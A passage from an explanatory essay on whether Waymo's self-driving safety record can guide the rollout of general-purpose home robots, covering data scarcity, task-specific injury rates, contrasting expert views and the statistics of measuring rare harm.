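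Data on hand movements is harder to get than driving data. Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers, points out that people drive billions of miles in everyday life, and developers can record that driving with cameras and sensors. There is no comparable store of recorded hand movements for a robot to learn from.

General-purpose robots' records are also harder to combine than those of cars. Every Waymo car does the same job with closely related software and hardware, so each mile adds to one total, and even then a record from Phoenix predicts little about Austin. General-purpose robots differ in their bodies and their tasks. An hour of folding shirts is poor evidence about an hour of carrying hot soup, and a combined injury rate could fall just because the robots spent more time folding shirts. Companies would need a separate record for each task and a human injury rate for the same task to compare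 it with.

These differences make Waymo's results a less reliable guide to another robot's safety. The case for reporting failures and counting encounters still holds, and the variety of tasks makes counting more necessary.

### Two readings of the record

The driving record can be read as encouraging, because developers released a partly learned system in stages, into a world it had not fully seen, and Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Jason Corso, a professor at the University of Michigan and a co-founder of Voxel51, wants home robots to follow the same path, which he calls the "self-driving car playbook" in *Beyond the CES hype* (Corso, 2026). Robotiq says newer robots can start further ahead because driving companies have already worked out how to limit learned behaviour, provide remote assistance and review incidents. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)*,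 a robotics blog post, predicts that people will operate home robots remotely at first, while the robots collect the data they need to work alone.

On the other reading, the driving record took more than a decade, narrow operating limits and constant human help to achieve, and the cars can still fail at a row of cones. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted in Understanding AI, say that learned robotic manipulation now feels like self-driving did that year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that humanoids will soon replace human workers, because they would first have to match human hands. He wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in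 under ten years.

Both readings fit the facts, but the encouraging one depends heavily on one company, Waymo. Although Cruise went through the same kinds of testing and permits in the same city, its crash rate was roughly six times as high. Releasing a system in stages doesn't make it safe, but it gives the company and its regulators chances to notice if it is unsafe.

Other robots may take less time than the discouraging reading suggests, since learning methods have improved quickly. In August 2026, the company Generalist said its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. But rare harm still has to be measured, however quickly robots learn. A thousand home robots working eight hours a day would take about a year to log 3 million hours. If they seriously injured nobody in that time, their maker could claim with 95% confidence a rate below one serious injury per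 million hours. At that rate, a million such robots would seriously injure about 2,900 people a year.
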